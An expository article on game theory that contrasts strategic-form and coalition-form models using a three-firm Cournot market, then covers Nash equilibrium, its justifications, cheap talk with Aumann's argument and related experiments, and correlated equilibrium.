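# Strategic-form and coalition-form games: how the two models differ and when to use each

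## One market described in two ways

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several decision-makers affect one another's results. Theorists call a precise description of such a situation a game, and the decision-makers its players. A player can be one person, but Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *A course in game theory*, also allow a group that decides as a unit, such as a firm. They define a game as a description of what the players can do and what they want, but not what they will do. A solution is a rule that picks out, for every game of a certain kind, the results we could expect.

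A strategic form (also called a normal form) lists the players, the strategies open to each, and the payoff to each from every combination of strategies. A coalition form lists the players and what each group of them can obtain by acting together. Modellers often apply both to the same situation, and the choice of form determines which questions they can ask. A market small enough to work out by hand shows the difference.

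### Three firms, each choosing an output

Three firms sell the same good, and buyers do not care which firm they buy from. If the firms sell Q units in total, every unit sells for 12 − Q. Production costs nothing, so a firm's profit is its output times the price. If output is in thousands of tonnes and the price is in thousands of dollars a tonne, profit is in millions of dollars. The price rule holds for every output, so above 12 units the price is negative and the firms pay to have the good taken away.

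Economists call this Cournot competition, after Augustin Cournot, who analysed firms of this kind in 1838. In its strategic form, the players are firms 1, 2 and 3, a strategy is any output from zero upwards, and the payoff is profit. If the firms choose q₁, q₂ and q₃, firm 1 gets q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), and the other two get the same expression with their own output in front. Forgó (2004), in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, describes the general form as a set of strategies for each player and a function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of choices. Each player chooses independently from their own set. Forgó also uses a market in which firms choose outputs as an example, and remarks that anti-trust law rules out cartels, which is one good reason to let each firm choose alone.

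A few combinations give the flavour:

| Outputs of firms 1, 2, 3 | Price | Payoffs to firms 1, 2, 3 | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 9, 9, 9 | 27 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 12, 12, 12 | 36 |
| 6, 0, 0 | 6 | 36, 0, 0 | 36 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 2 | 12, 6, 2 | 20 |
| 5, 5, 5 | −3 | −15, −15, −15 | −45 |

The firms' total earnings depend only on their combined output Q and equal Q(12 − Q), or 36 − (Q − 6)². The three firms can therefore earn at most 36 together, which they do exactly when Q = 6. If they act separately, they produce 9 units and earn 27 in total. Each firm produces 3 units, which is the Nash equilibrium of this market (no firm gains by changing only its own output).

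### The same firms, group by group

A coalition is any non-empty group of players, including a single player. Three firms can form seven coalitions: three single firms, three pairs, and the grand coalition of all three. The coalition form assigns each coalition S a coalition value v(S), the total payoff that S can secure and divide among its members. The grand coalition's value is 36, since three firms acting as one would limit output to 6 units.

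The other six entries are harder to determine. The amount firms 1 and 2 can earn as a pair depends on how much firm 3 produces, so the modeller has to assume something about firm 3 before writing down a number. The lecture notes *Cooperative Game Theory* point out this difficulty in markets of this kind. Only the grand coalition avoids it, because it has no outsiders.

One way to keep track of the outsiders is to use a partition, which splits all the players into separate coalitions. Three firms have five possible partitions: everyone apart, everyone together, or one of three pairs with the remaining firm on its own. With everyone apart, each firm earns 9, for a total of 27. With everyone together, the total is 36. Abe (2019), in *Cartel formation in Cournot competition with asymmetric costs*, uses the same market with 1 instead of 12 in the price rule, and finds profits of 1/16 for each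 of three separate firms and 1/4 for a single cartel. Output and price are both 12 times as large here, so profits are 144 times as large, and Abe's fractions become 9 and 36.

A single number is enough to describe a coalition only if its members can divide that amount as they like. This requires transferable payoff, which players can pass to one another one for one, as with money. The assumption goes back to the founding book of the subject, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), in which von Neumann and Morgenstern supposed that everyone in the economy pursues money, and that money is divisible, freely transferable and identical with whatever satisfaction each person wants. They presented this as a simplification that let them get on with another problem. In *Games in Coalitional Form*, Kalai (2007) gives a narrower condition. The single-number description is accurate if each player's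 satisfaction is the sum of a money amount and a separate term for everything else, and if the players have enough funds to make the payments. Where that fails, a coalition has to be described by the set of payoff combinations it can achieve.

The assumption is mild for profit-seeking firms, and in this market they could almost do without payments. Output costs nothing to produce, so the firms can split the 36 in any proportion by splitting the 6 units in that proportion. For example, outputs of 3, 2 and 1 yield profits of 18, 12 and 6.

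### What drops out of each description

In the strategic form, the second and third rows of the table above are very different outcomes. Every firm earns 12 when outputs are 2, 2, 2, but firm 1 earns all 36 when outputs are 6, 0, 0. In the coalition form, both are ways for the grand coalition to earn 36. How the firms produced the money no longer matters, because they can divide it afterwards.

Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, describes the move to the coalition form as the last of several steps away from detail. The fullest description is a game tree, which shows every move in order and what each player knows when moving. Removing timing and information but keeping the strategies gives the strategic form. Removing the strategies as well gives the coalition form, which does not explain the choices behind a coalition's payoffs. *Coalitional Game Theory*, a set of course slides by Jackson,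 Leyton-Brown and Shoham, explicitly sets aside how members make individual choices and how they coordinate, and takes each coalition's payoff as given.

The strategic form can capture more about timing than Serrano's account might suggest, because a strategy can be an entire plan. If firm 2 can set next year's output after seeing what firm 1 produces this year, then a strategy for firm 2 is a rule that covers every output firm 1 might choose. Firm 2 can settle on that rule in advance, without knowing firm 1's plan. Myerson (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*, treats this as the reason why a model of independent, simultaneous choices can represent situations that unfold over time. The list of strategies does become much longer.

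The coalition form handles private information less well than the strategic form, as Myerson illustrates. Early reviewers of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book liked the example of one seller, one valuable object and two possible buyers. In Richard Stone's 1948 version, one buyer was willing to pay more, while the other knew more about the prices of similar objects. A modern economist would see an auction with unequal information and ask how each buyer should bid. Stone followed the book's method and analysed which coalitions the three might form, which left out the questions about information.

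The strategic form also has gaps. Under the payoff formula, all three firms would be better off at 2 units each than at 3, but the formula has no place for a pact between firms 1 and 2 or a payment from one firm to another. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, van Damme (2014) states the convention behind this: the model is complete, its rules bind the players, and a contract counts only if the rules explicitly provide for it. A modeller who thinks side payments matter has to add them as moves.

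Sometimes there are no moves to write down. Kalai describes three municipalities that need water purification plants. Building separately would cost them 20, 30 and 50 million dollars, or 100 million in total, while one plant for all three would cost 80 million. A shared plant would cost 40 million for the first two, 60 million for the first and third, and 80 million for the second and third. The municipalities clearly should build one plant together, so the open question is how to split the 80 million, and the list of costs by group is the natural starting point.

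### Two sets of questions

According to Kalai, strategic theory focuses on how payoff-maximising players choose their strategies, and coalitional theory on which coalitions form and how they distribute payoffs. Brandenburger and Stuart (2004), in *Biform Games*, make a similar distinction for business. The strategic model suits decisions such as whether to enter a market or how much capacity to build, while the coalition model suits judging how much power firms, suppliers and customers have, and so how much of the value each will capture.

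For the three firms, an analyst would use the strategic form to study how much firm 2 will produce, and the coalition form to study whether it will join a cartel, with whom, and what share of the 36 it can bargain for.

| | Strategic form | Coalition form |
|---|---|---|
| What the modeller writes down | Players, strategies, and a payoff to each player from every combination of strategies | Players, and the value of every coalition |
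| The three-firm market | Each firm picks an output; firm 1 earns q₁(12 − Q) | All three firms together can earn 36; smaller groups need an assumption about outsiders |
| What drops out | Pacts and side payments, unless the modeller adds them as moves | Outputs, prices, and how members coordinate |
| Main question | What will each player do? | Who joins whom, and who gets what? |
| Typical answer | A combination of strategies, such as 3 units each | A partition and a division, such as one cartel sharing 36 as 12, 12, 12 |

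Theorists have given "who gets what" far more attention than "who joins whom". Serrano concentrates on the case in which the grand coalition forms. Kalai assumes that separate coalitions never lose by merging, and sets aside the question of which ones will form. Von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted from the start that a theory could answer that question. In a game where any two of three players can profit by combining against the third, they expected a theory to predict how two partners would have to divide the gains to keep either from deserting, but not which two would join.

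### Why the usual labels mislead

Textbooks commonly call the strategic form "noncooperative" and the coalition form "cooperative". Players in both models want the highest payoff for themselves, although the names suggest that they are hostile in one and friendly in the other. In the coalition form, each firm still wants the largest share of the 36 it can get and will threaten to leave to get it. According to van Damme, the models differ in what players are allowed to do. Cooperative theory lets them negotiate, form coalitions and make binding agreements, which some outside mechanism enforces. Noncooperative theory assumes no such mechanism, but players can still cooperate if keeping to the agreement suits each of them. Brandenburger and Stuart call the terms "perhaps unfortunate" because cooperative theory is also a good tool for studying competition.

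Osborne and Rubinstein object that the terms "cooperative" and "noncooperative" "do not express well" how the models differ. They distinguish the models by their primitives, the things a modeller specifies at the outset rather than derives. The primitives are the possible actions of individual players in one kind of model and the possible joint actions of groups in the other. This seems the cleaner distinction, because a reader can check it by looking at the model, without judging whether the players are inclined to cooperate or whether courts would enforce their promises. The two accounts usually agree, because a modeller who takes a group's joint action as given has generally already assumed that something will hold the members to it.

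### Where the two forms came from

The firms in Cournot's 1838 model chose their outputs independently, but Cournot did not separate the method from the particular market. Myerson's history traces the general idea of a strategy to a 1921 remark by the mathematician Émile Borel, which John von Neumann developed into a full model in 1928, with players who each choose a strategy without knowing the others' choices. For games with more than two players, von Neumann dropped the independence and assumed that players would coordinate in coalitions. His 1944 book with the economist Oskar Morgenstern introduced both theories to a wide readership but emphasized the coalition form, because they thought that choosing an ally becomes the crucial matter once there is a third player. John Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) instead built a theory on the "absence of coalitions", in which each participant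 acts without collaborating or communicating with anyone else. The theory allows any finite number of players, and their interests need not be opposed. Nash also proposed to bring coalitions back in by treating negotiations as moves in a larger non-cooperative game. Some later authors concluded that the strategic form is more basic than the coalition form, a view that Osborne and Rubinstein reject.

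## Choosing alone: the strategic form and Nash equilibrium

Three firms that set their outputs separately each produce 3 units. Deriving that number requires notation for the strategic form and a rule for deciding which combinations of choices are stable.

A game in strategic form has players numbered 1 to n. Each player i has a set Sᵢ of one or more strategies and a payoff function uᵢ that assigns a number to every combination of strategies (s₁, …, sₙ).

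Osborne and Rubinstein start from each player's ranking of the combinations. Payoffs only record this ranking, with a higher number for a better outcome. A game differs from an ordinary decision because each player ranks whole combinations, so firm 1 cares about firm 2's output as well as its own. The players choose independently, but not necessarily at the same time. Osborne and Rubinstein imagine players at separate terminals who each send a choice to a central computer and learn their payoffs after it has received every choice.

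Write s₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except player i. A best response to s₋ᵢ is a strategy that gives player i the highest payoff available when the others play s₋ᵢ. A Nash equilibrium is a combination s* in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others':

uᵢ(s*ᵢ, s*₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s*₋ᵢ) for every player i and every strategy sᵢ in Sᵢ.

The definition uses ≥ rather than >, so a player may have other strategies that do equally well. It also suggests that we can find an equilibrium by working out each player's best responses to everything the others might do, then looking for a combination in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others'.

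### Solving the three-firm market

Let R be the combined output of firms 2 and 3. Firm 1 earns q₁(12 − R − q₁), which equals

((12 − R)/2)² − (q₁ − (12 − R)/2)².

Firm 1 cannot change the first square. The second square is subtracted, so firm 1 does best when that square is zero. This happens at q₁ = (12 − R)/2, which is half the difference between 12 and the others' total output. If the others already make 12 or more, firm 1 cannot sell at a positive price, so its best output is zero.

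In equilibrium this rule holds for all three firms. For firm 1 it gives 2q₁ = 12 − q₂ − q₃, or q₁ + Q = 12, where Q is total output. Likewise, q₂ + Q = 12 and q₃ + Q = 12, so all three outputs equal 12 − Q. If each firm produces q, then Q = 3q and 4q = 12, so q = 3. The price is 3 and each firm earns 9. No equilibrium has a firm producing zero, because that would require a total output of 12 or more, and any firm still producing would then earn nothing or lose money and do better to cut back.

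Firm 1 earns 9 by producing 3 and can't do better by changing its output alone. If it drops to 2, the price rises to 4 and it earns 8. If it goes up to 4, the price falls to 2 and it again earns 8. The outputs 2, 2, 2 are not an equilibrium, although each firm earns 12. A firm whose rivals produce 4 between them does best to produce 4 itself, which earns it 16 and reduces the other two firms' profits to 8 each.

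### An equilibrium that both players dislike

The prisoner's dilemma has the same unhappy feature in its smallest form. Police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both confess, each gets three years in prison. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets four years. If neither does, each gets one year. Taking the payoff as four minus the years served gives Osborne and Rubinstein's version of the game (the first number is suspect 1's payoff):

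| | Suspect 2 stays silent | Suspect 2 confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Suspect 1 stays silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Suspect 1 confesses** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other suspect stays silent, confessing gives a suspect 4 rather than 3. If the other confesses, it gives 1 rather than 0. Both confessing is therefore the only equilibrium, and they get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had stayed silent.

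A suspect can choose well without guessing what the other will do, but a firm's best output ranges from 6 down to 0 depending on how much its rivals produce.

### Random choices and Nash's theorem

Some games have no equilibrium in definite choices. In Matching Pennies, two people each show heads or tails. Person 1 wins a dollar from person 2 if the coins match, and loses a dollar to person 2 if they differ. Whatever the two choose, the loser would have won by switching.

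Theorists deal with this by letting players randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's original, or pure, strategies. Players randomise independently and care about their average payoff, so the size of the payoffs now matters as well as their order. If each person in Matching Pennies shows heads half the time, the other averages zero whatever they do, so neither can gain by changing.

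In any mixed equilibrium of a finite game, all the pure strategies that a player uses must give the same expected payoff, since otherwise the player would shift probability towards the better ones. This makes mixed equilibria easy to compute. Suppose two friends want to go to a concert together. If both choose Bach, friend 1 gets 2 and friend 2 gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, friend 1 gets 1 and friend 2 gets 2. If they go separately, both get 0. Going to either concert together is an equilibrium, and there is also a mixed one. If friend 2 picks Bach with probability p, friend 1 expects 2p from Bach and 1 − p from Stravinsky, which are equal at p = 1/3. Similarly, friend 1 picks Bach with probability 2/3. They then meet with probability 4/9 and expect 2/3 each, which is less than the 1 either would get from always attending their less favoured concert together.

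Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and finitely many pure strategies has at least one equilibrium, possibly a mixed one. The 1951 version of the proof rests on an adjustment rule. Take any combination of mixed strategies. For each pure strategy of each player, compute how much the player would gain by switching to it outright while the others stay put, and count the gain as zero if there is none. Then replace each probability by

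(old probability + gain from that strategy) / (1 + sum of that player's gains).

In Matching Pennies, if both people always show heads, person 2 would gain 2 by switching to tails, so the rule changes person 2's probability of showing tails to 2/3. If both people show heads half the time, neither can gain by switching, so the rule leaves their probabilities unchanged.

The rule is continuous, meaning that small changes in the probabilities produce small changes in the result, and it turns any combination of mixed strategies into another one. The set of all such combinations is closed, bounded and convex, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves at least one combination unchanged. That combination is an equilibrium. Among the pure strategies a player uses, at least one does no better than the player's current average, so its gain is zero. If another strategy offered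 that player a positive gain, the denominator would exceed 1 and the rule would reduce the probability of the zero-gain strategy. Because the rule leaves every probability unchanged at this combination, no player can gain by switching strategies.

The theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that there is only one, or that repeating the adjustment leads to it. It also does not cover the three firms, because they can choose any output. Osborne and Rubinstein prove a companion result for that case, which requires that strategy sets be convex, closed and bounded, and that payoffs be continuous and have no separate peaks as a player varies their own choice. The market meets these conditions if we exclude outputs above 12, which does not change the equilibria because no firm ever wants to make more than 6.

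The meaning of a mixed strategy is less settled. Osborne and Rubinstein disagree about it in their own book and initial the paragraphs that give their separate views. Rubinstein objects that a tax office audits at random to deter evasion and is not indifferent between auditing and not auditing, though a mixed equilibrium requires it to be. Osborne thinks the mix can describe how people behave over many rounds against changing opponents. Their book also presents the economist John Harsanyi's idea that each player makes a definite choice, which looks random to the others only because it depends on small differences in payoff that they cannot see.

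### Why anyone would play an equilibrium

Nash's doctoral thesis gave two explanations of equilibrium, in a section that he cut from the published article. Giocoli (2004) reconstructs both in *Nash Equilibrium*. One treats equilibrium as a rational prediction about a game played once. The prediction should be unique, the players should be able to deduce it, and knowing it should not lead anyone to act against it. For this, the players must know the whole structure of the game. Nash called this interpretation "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing" one.

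Even common knowledge that every firm maximises profit may not lead firms to the equilibrium. Suppose the three firms know the market, know that all of them maximise profit, know that they all know this, and so on without end. No firm will make more than 6, the best response to rivals who make nothing. Its two rivals will then make between 0 and 12 together, and every output from 0 to 6 is a best response to some total in that range. The firms therefore can't narrow the range to the equilibrium output of 3 by this reasoning. Two firms could narrow it. If a rival makes at most 6, the best response is at least 3, and if a rival makes at least 3, the best response is at most 4.5. Repeating these steps narrows the range until both firms make 4.

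*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) shows that players also need knowledge of one another's beliefs. If rational players know their own payoffs and what the others will do, their choices form an equilibrium almost by definition. The case is harder when players have only conjectures, meaning probabilities they attach to the others' actions. With two players, it is enough that both know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know each other's conjectures. The conjectures then form an equilibrium. With three or more, the result also assumes that the conjectures are common knowledge (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on) and that the players' beliefs differ only because they have seen different information. The paper gives examples in which the result fails when one of these conditions is missing. The conditions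 are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by chance, and they look very demanding for three firms meeting for the first time.

Osborne and Rubinstein mostly prefer to interpret equilibrium as a **stable convention**. Players know from long experience how people in the other roles behave, and each finds that their own usual action is the best reply. They need not know the others' payoffs or work out the others' reasoning. This interpretation requires the occasions to be unconnected, so that nobody chooses today based on how others will react later. It fits strangers passing on a pavement but not three firms that meet every year, since repeated play can change what the firms are willing to do. It also assumes that the convention already exists.

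In Nash's other explanation, which the thesis called "mass action", equilibrium results from adjustment. Each role in the game has a large population of players, who are matched at random. They need not understand the game and only notice how well each strategy has done. If the frequencies of the strategies settle down, only the strategies with the highest payoff remain in use, and the frequencies form an equilibrium. Nash expected this to hold only approximately in practice.

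Whether play settles at the equilibrium can depend on how the players adjust. In the market example, suppose each firm makes its best response to what the others produced last year. Starting from zero, all three firms produce 6, then drop back to zero because each faces a combined rival output of 12, and this cycle repeats forever. If they take turns instead, their successive outputs are 6, 3, 1.5, 3.75, 3.375 and about 2.44, and they converge to the equilibrium output of 3 each.

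### The argument from a published theory

A well-known defence of equilibrium does not depend on how players reach it. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave it in 1957, and van Damme (1991) uses it to motivate the concept in *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium*. Suppose a theorist publicly recommends one strategy to each player. If the recommended combination is not an equilibrium, at least one player who expects the others to comply will do something else. For example, if the theorist told the three firms to make 2 units each, any firm that expected the others to comply would have a reason to make 4. Van Damme calls such a theory a "self-destroying prophecy". Myerson reaches the same conclusion from the social scientist's point of view. If a prediction is not an equilibrium, teaching just one person to pursue their own interests better would change the outcome, so a bad result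 may be due to that person's mistake rather than the institution under study.

The argument assumes that the theorist predicts a single combination. Publishing a prediction that says only that each firm will make between 0 and 6 units would not give any firm a reason to depart from it either. *The Logic of Rational Play in Games of Perfect Information* (Bonanno, 1991) states the common view with the right condition, that if a rational solution exists, it must be a Nash equilibrium.

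It also assumes that every reader expects the others to comply. For example, two people who both prefer Mozart to Mahler might get 2 each if they meet at Mozart, 1 each if they meet at Mahler, and nothing if they go to different concerts. A recommendation of Mahler passes the test. But both would gain if they both ignored it, and each knows that the other can see this. Either of them should go to Mozart if they think the chance that the other will go there is above one in three.

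Even if we grant both assumptions, the argument only rules out candidates. Giocoli, following the economist Ken Binmore, calls this a negative justification and contrasts it with games of pure opposition. In Matching Pennies, showing heads half the time guarantees an average of zero against any opponent, which is a reason to do it. A firm that makes 3 units has no such guarantee. If its rivals make 6 each, the price is −3 and the firm loses 9. The argument is useful for ruling out theories, but much less useful as advice to a player.

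### What equilibrium leaves open

Many games have several equilibria. In one of Nash's own examples, the two players' payoffs are 1 and 2 in one equilibrium and 2 and 1 in another, and both players lose if they fail to coordinate. The definition of equilibrium doesn't favour either, yet Nash remarked that empirical trials tended towards the first. A likely reason is that its strategies are safer. Against an opponent who flips a coin, they average 0 and 0.5, while the strategies of the other equilibrium average −1 and −1.5. Myerson points to the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, which explains how players choose an equilibrium by something outside the strategic form. Anything that draws everyone's attention to one equilibrium, such as a tradition, can lead the players to choose it.

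Some equilibria also depend on threats that nobody would carry out. Suppose firm 3 is idle and firm 1 sets its output before firm 2. Firm 2 plans to make 6 if firm 1 makes nothing, and 12 if firm 1 makes anything at all. Any output would then lose money for firm 1, so it makes nothing, and firm 2 earns 36. Neither firm gains by changing only its own plan. But if firm 1 did produce, making 12 would lose money for firm 2 too. Van Damme reviews many stricter definitions meant to exclude such cases, beginning with Reinhard Selten's 1965 requirement that the plans also form an equilibrium in every part of the game that is itself a game.

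The definition covers only changes by one player at a time. At 3, 3, 3, firms 1 and 2 could cut their combined output from 6 to 4.5 and earn 20.25 between them instead of 18, if firm 3 stayed at 3.

Nash equilibrium also does not determine how to divide the gains from a cartel. The firms could split the cartel's profit of 36 equally by producing 2, 2 and 2, or unequally by producing 3, 2 and 1, which would leave firm 3 worse off than with no cartel. Neither is an equilibrium, because in each case some firm would gain by producing more, so the firms cannot use equilibrium to choose between the two.

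## Talk without enforcement

Suppose the three firms meet the evening before they set their outputs and agree to make 2 units each. The next morning each firm can still produce what it likes, and if it expects the others to keep their word, it does best to make 4 units.

Nash assumed that players in noncooperative games neither collaborate nor communicate, while players in cooperative games can communicate and form coalitions, which an umpire enforces. This leaves out the common case in which people can talk but nobody will hold them to what they say. In Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, John Harsanyi classifies games by enforcement alone. He calls a game cooperative if players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats, and he considers Nash's ban on communication needlessly restrictive. Under his definition, players who can only talk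 are still in the strategic model.

### What talk can change

Theorists call messages cheap talk if they bind nobody and do not directly affect payoffs. To include them, a modeller adds a first stage in which players send messages. A strategy then consists of a message and a rule for choosing an action after hearing the others' messages.

Adding this stage never removes an equilibrium of the original game, because if everyone ignores the messages, nobody gains by sending a different one or by starting to listen. If everyone hears every message, talk cannot add new outcomes to agree on either. The payoffs are unchanged, so whatever the players do after talking must form an equilibrium of the original game. The three-firm market has only one equilibrium, so the firms will make 3 units each after any conversation.

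One firm cannot get a better result through talk alone either. Suppose firm 1 announces an output of x and the others believe it. Each of them then produces (12 − x)/3, and firm 1's best response is 2 + x/3, which equals x only when x = 3. If firm 1 announced 6, for example, its rivals would produce 2 each, and firm 1 would then want to produce 4 instead of 6.

Harsanyi thought that communication without enforcement would not really help players reach a cooperative outcome. This is right for the three firms, but too strong for games with several equilibria, where talk can help players choose one. For example, the two friends want to go to a concert together, either Bach or Stravinsky. Friend 1 wants friend 2 to come to whichever concert friend 1 plans to attend, and so has no reason to lie. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, calls a message of this kind self-signalling, because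 the sender wants the other player to believe it only if it is true. If only one friend can speak, that friend can name their favourite concert and expect company. If both speak at once, they may name different concerts and still not know which one to attend.

### Aumann's argument

The mathematician Robert Aumann argued that talk can fail even when an agreement would be an equilibrium and both players would like it best. The argument comes from Aumann (1990), *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, and uses this game:

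| | Player 2 plays risky | Player 2 plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays risky** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Player 1 plays safe** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both playing risky is an equilibrium, and so is both playing safe. Suppose the players talk first and agree to play risky. Aumann argued against relying on this agreement, even though neither player gains by breaking it if the other keeps it.

1. The promise costs nothing and binds nobody.
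2. Each player wants the other to play risky, whatever they plan to do themselves. A player who plays risky gets 9 rather than 0 if the other does too. A player who plays safe gets 8 rather than 7.
3. A player who plans to play safe therefore has as good a reason to promise "risky" as a player who means it.
4. The listener can work this out, so the promise tells the listener nothing about what the speaker will do.
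5. A listener who has learned nothing has no reason to change plans.

The conclusion is only that the agreement makes no difference. Two players who would have trusted each other without talking may still both play risky, but that trust has to be strong. If p is the chance that the other player plays risky, playing risky yields 9p on average and playing safe yields 8p + 7(1 − p), so risky is better only if p is above 7/8.

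In 1988, Harsanyi and Selten proposed that rational players should choose an equilibrium that is better for everyone when there is one. They also defined risk dominance, which in a game like this favours the equilibrium where the product of the two players' losses from switching alone is larger. Here the product is 7 × 7 = 49 for safe play and 1 × 1 = 1 for risky play. Harsanyi wrote in 1995 that Aumann's argument had persuaded him to rely only on risk dominance.

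The economist Joseph Farrell answered in 1988 that the argument depends on when the speaker decides what to do. Step 3 is compelling if a player decides to play safe before choosing what to say. But a player who speaks first, decides afterwards, and expects the listener to believe the promise gets 9 by keeping it and 8 by breaking it. Farrell and Matthew Rabin later called such a message self-committing, meaning the speaker wants to carry it out if the listener believes it. They granted the force of Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would bring the players to the better equilibrium anyway.

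Both positions are consistent, as Charness points out. Keeping promises is best if players expect others to believe them, but promises are empty if players expect others to ignore them. Logic does not determine which expectation people hold, so economists had students play the game and paid them according to the results.

### What players did with their promises

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, compared two games at the University of Manchester. In both, each player earned 1,000 points if both played risky, and a player who took the risk alone got nothing. In the first game, playing safe always earned 800, so a player who meant to play safe did not care what the other did, and step 2 of Aumann's argument failed. In the second, playing safe earned 900 against a risky player and 700 against a safe one, so step 2 held, and the break-even point was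 7/8, as in Aumann's game. In the main experiment, 160 participants each played ten rounds, with a new opponent every time. In half of the sessions, both players typed an announcement of their intended move before choosing, and were told that they did not have to stick to it.

Participants made similar announcements in the two games but behaved very differently afterwards. In the first game, both players announced "risky" 148 times and both kept their word 137 times. In the second, both announced it 130 times and both kept their word only 32 times. After these mutual promises in the second game, only half of the choices were risky, far below the 7/8 needed to make trusting the other player worthwhile. Talk still raised risky play somewhat, but it also raised the share of pairs whose choices did not match from 27% to 47%.

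Charness found almost the opposite. The 252 participants in Barcelona, mostly undergraduates, played ten rounds with changing partners. In each pair, one player wrote on a slip of paper what they intended to play, and then both chose. Both got 90 pesetas if both played risky and 70 if both played safe. If only one played risky, the safe player got 80 and the risky player got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version. The version with 0 is Aumann's game with every payoff multiplied by ten. Senders promised to play risky 95% of the time, and both players did so in 282 of the 315 pairs where the sender had promised it. With Aumann's payoffs, 79 of 89 senders (89%) kept the promise, just enough to make trusting them worthwhile.

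To test Farrell's point about timing, Charness also ran sessions in which senders chose their action before writing the message, and receivers knew this. Promises became much less reliable. Of six groups of players, two ended up almost always choosing the risky action, two ended up almost always choosing the safe one, and two stayed mixed.

| Experiment | Who announces | Both play risky, no talk | Both play risky, with talk |
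|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, safe play always pays 800 | Both, before choosing | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, safe play pays 700 or 900 | Both, before choosing | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness, all three versions | One, before choosing | 16% | 86% |
| Charness, version where a lone risk-taker gets 10 | One, after choosing | 13% | 38% |

The payoffs don't explain the difference between Manchester and Barcelona. When Charness used the Manchester payoffs from the second game with one-way written messages, both players played risky 84% of the time. The remaining possible explanations are the number of speakers, handwriting rather than typing, and what students in each place expected of one another, which Charness could not separate. Together, the results suggest that Aumann identified a real weakness in promises that appears only in some settings, and that the strict claim that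 such promises carry no information is false for most of the people tested.

Removing the incentive to lie does not guarantee a good outcome either. Clark and colleagues ran a third game in which safe play paid 900 against a safe player but 700 against a risky one, so a player who meant to play safe wanted the other to know it. Players mostly kept their agreements, but only about half of the announcements were "risky", and play settled on the safe equilibrium. They suspect that 900 was too close to the 1,000 available when both played risky to be worth the risk.

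In later work on Farrell's distinction, *Believing when Credible*, Schlag and Vida (2015) model talk about future plans and talk about past actions separately. They look for equilibria in which players believe messages whenever they can, and their predictions for Aumann's game agree with the long-standing intuition about it.

### Promises in the prisoner's dilemma

A promise to stay silent in the prisoner's dilemma is weaker than a promise to play risky in Aumann's game. Suspects want the other to stay silent whatever they themselves plan to do, so the promise is not self-signalling. It is not self-committing either, because a suspect does better to confess even if the other believes the promise. Charness used a version that paid each player 90 if both cooperated and 70 if neither did. If only one defected, the defector got 120 and the other player got 10. Senders promised to cooperate in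 71 of 90 pairs, but only 7 of those 71 senders did. Both players cooperated in just one of these pairs. The experiment had no version without messages, so it does not show whether talk had any effect.

Other experiments with the same conflict between private and group interest found that talk helps a good deal. Charness cites Isaac and Walker (1988), who found communication very effective when people chose how much to contribute to a shared fund, and Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee (1977), who found that talking in person raised contributions. These results need not contradict the theory that a player who only wants money should defect after any conversation. The experimenter sets the money, but the payoffs in a game are supposed to include everything the players care about. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), written to explain Aumann's Nobel prize,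 notes that if the numbers are only sums of money, a rational player may well cooperate out of concern for the other. Someone who hates breaking their word is not in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the cash amounts look like one. This is difficult to model because modellers seldom know in advance how much people dislike breaking their word.

### A mediator who advises but cannot compel

All of these messages reach both players. Aumann showed in 1974 that players can do better if each receives a private signal and the signals are related. The game of chicken is the standard illustration. Suppose two countries dispute a piece of territory, and each can mobilise its army or refrain:

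| | Country 2 refrains | Country 2 mobilises |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 refrains** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Country 1 mobilises** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria in pure strategies, and in each, one country mobilises and the other gives way. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each country mobilises with probability 1/3. Both then mobilise one time in nine, and each country gets 14/3, or about 4.67, on average. The countries could also toss a coin in public to decide who gives way, which would avoid war and give each 4.5 on average.

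A mediator can improve on all of this for both countries. The mediator picks one of three combinations at random, each with probability 1/3: both refrain, only country 1 mobilises, or only country 2 mobilises. The mediator then tells each country only its own part. A country told to mobilise knows that the other was told to refrain, so it gets 7 by mobilising and 6 by refraining. A country told to refrain knows only that the other is equally likely to have been told either. It gets (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average by refraining and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 by mobilising. Each country therefore does best to follow the advice, and each gets (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5 on average.

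Aumann called this a correlated equilibrium. It is a probability p(s) for every combination of strategies s, such that a player who learns only their own part cannot gain by doing something else. In symbols, for every player i, every strategy sᵢ that the mediator might recommend and every alternative tᵢ,

Σ p(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over everything the others might do. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' parts are statistically independent, so that learning your own part tells you nothing about anyone else's.

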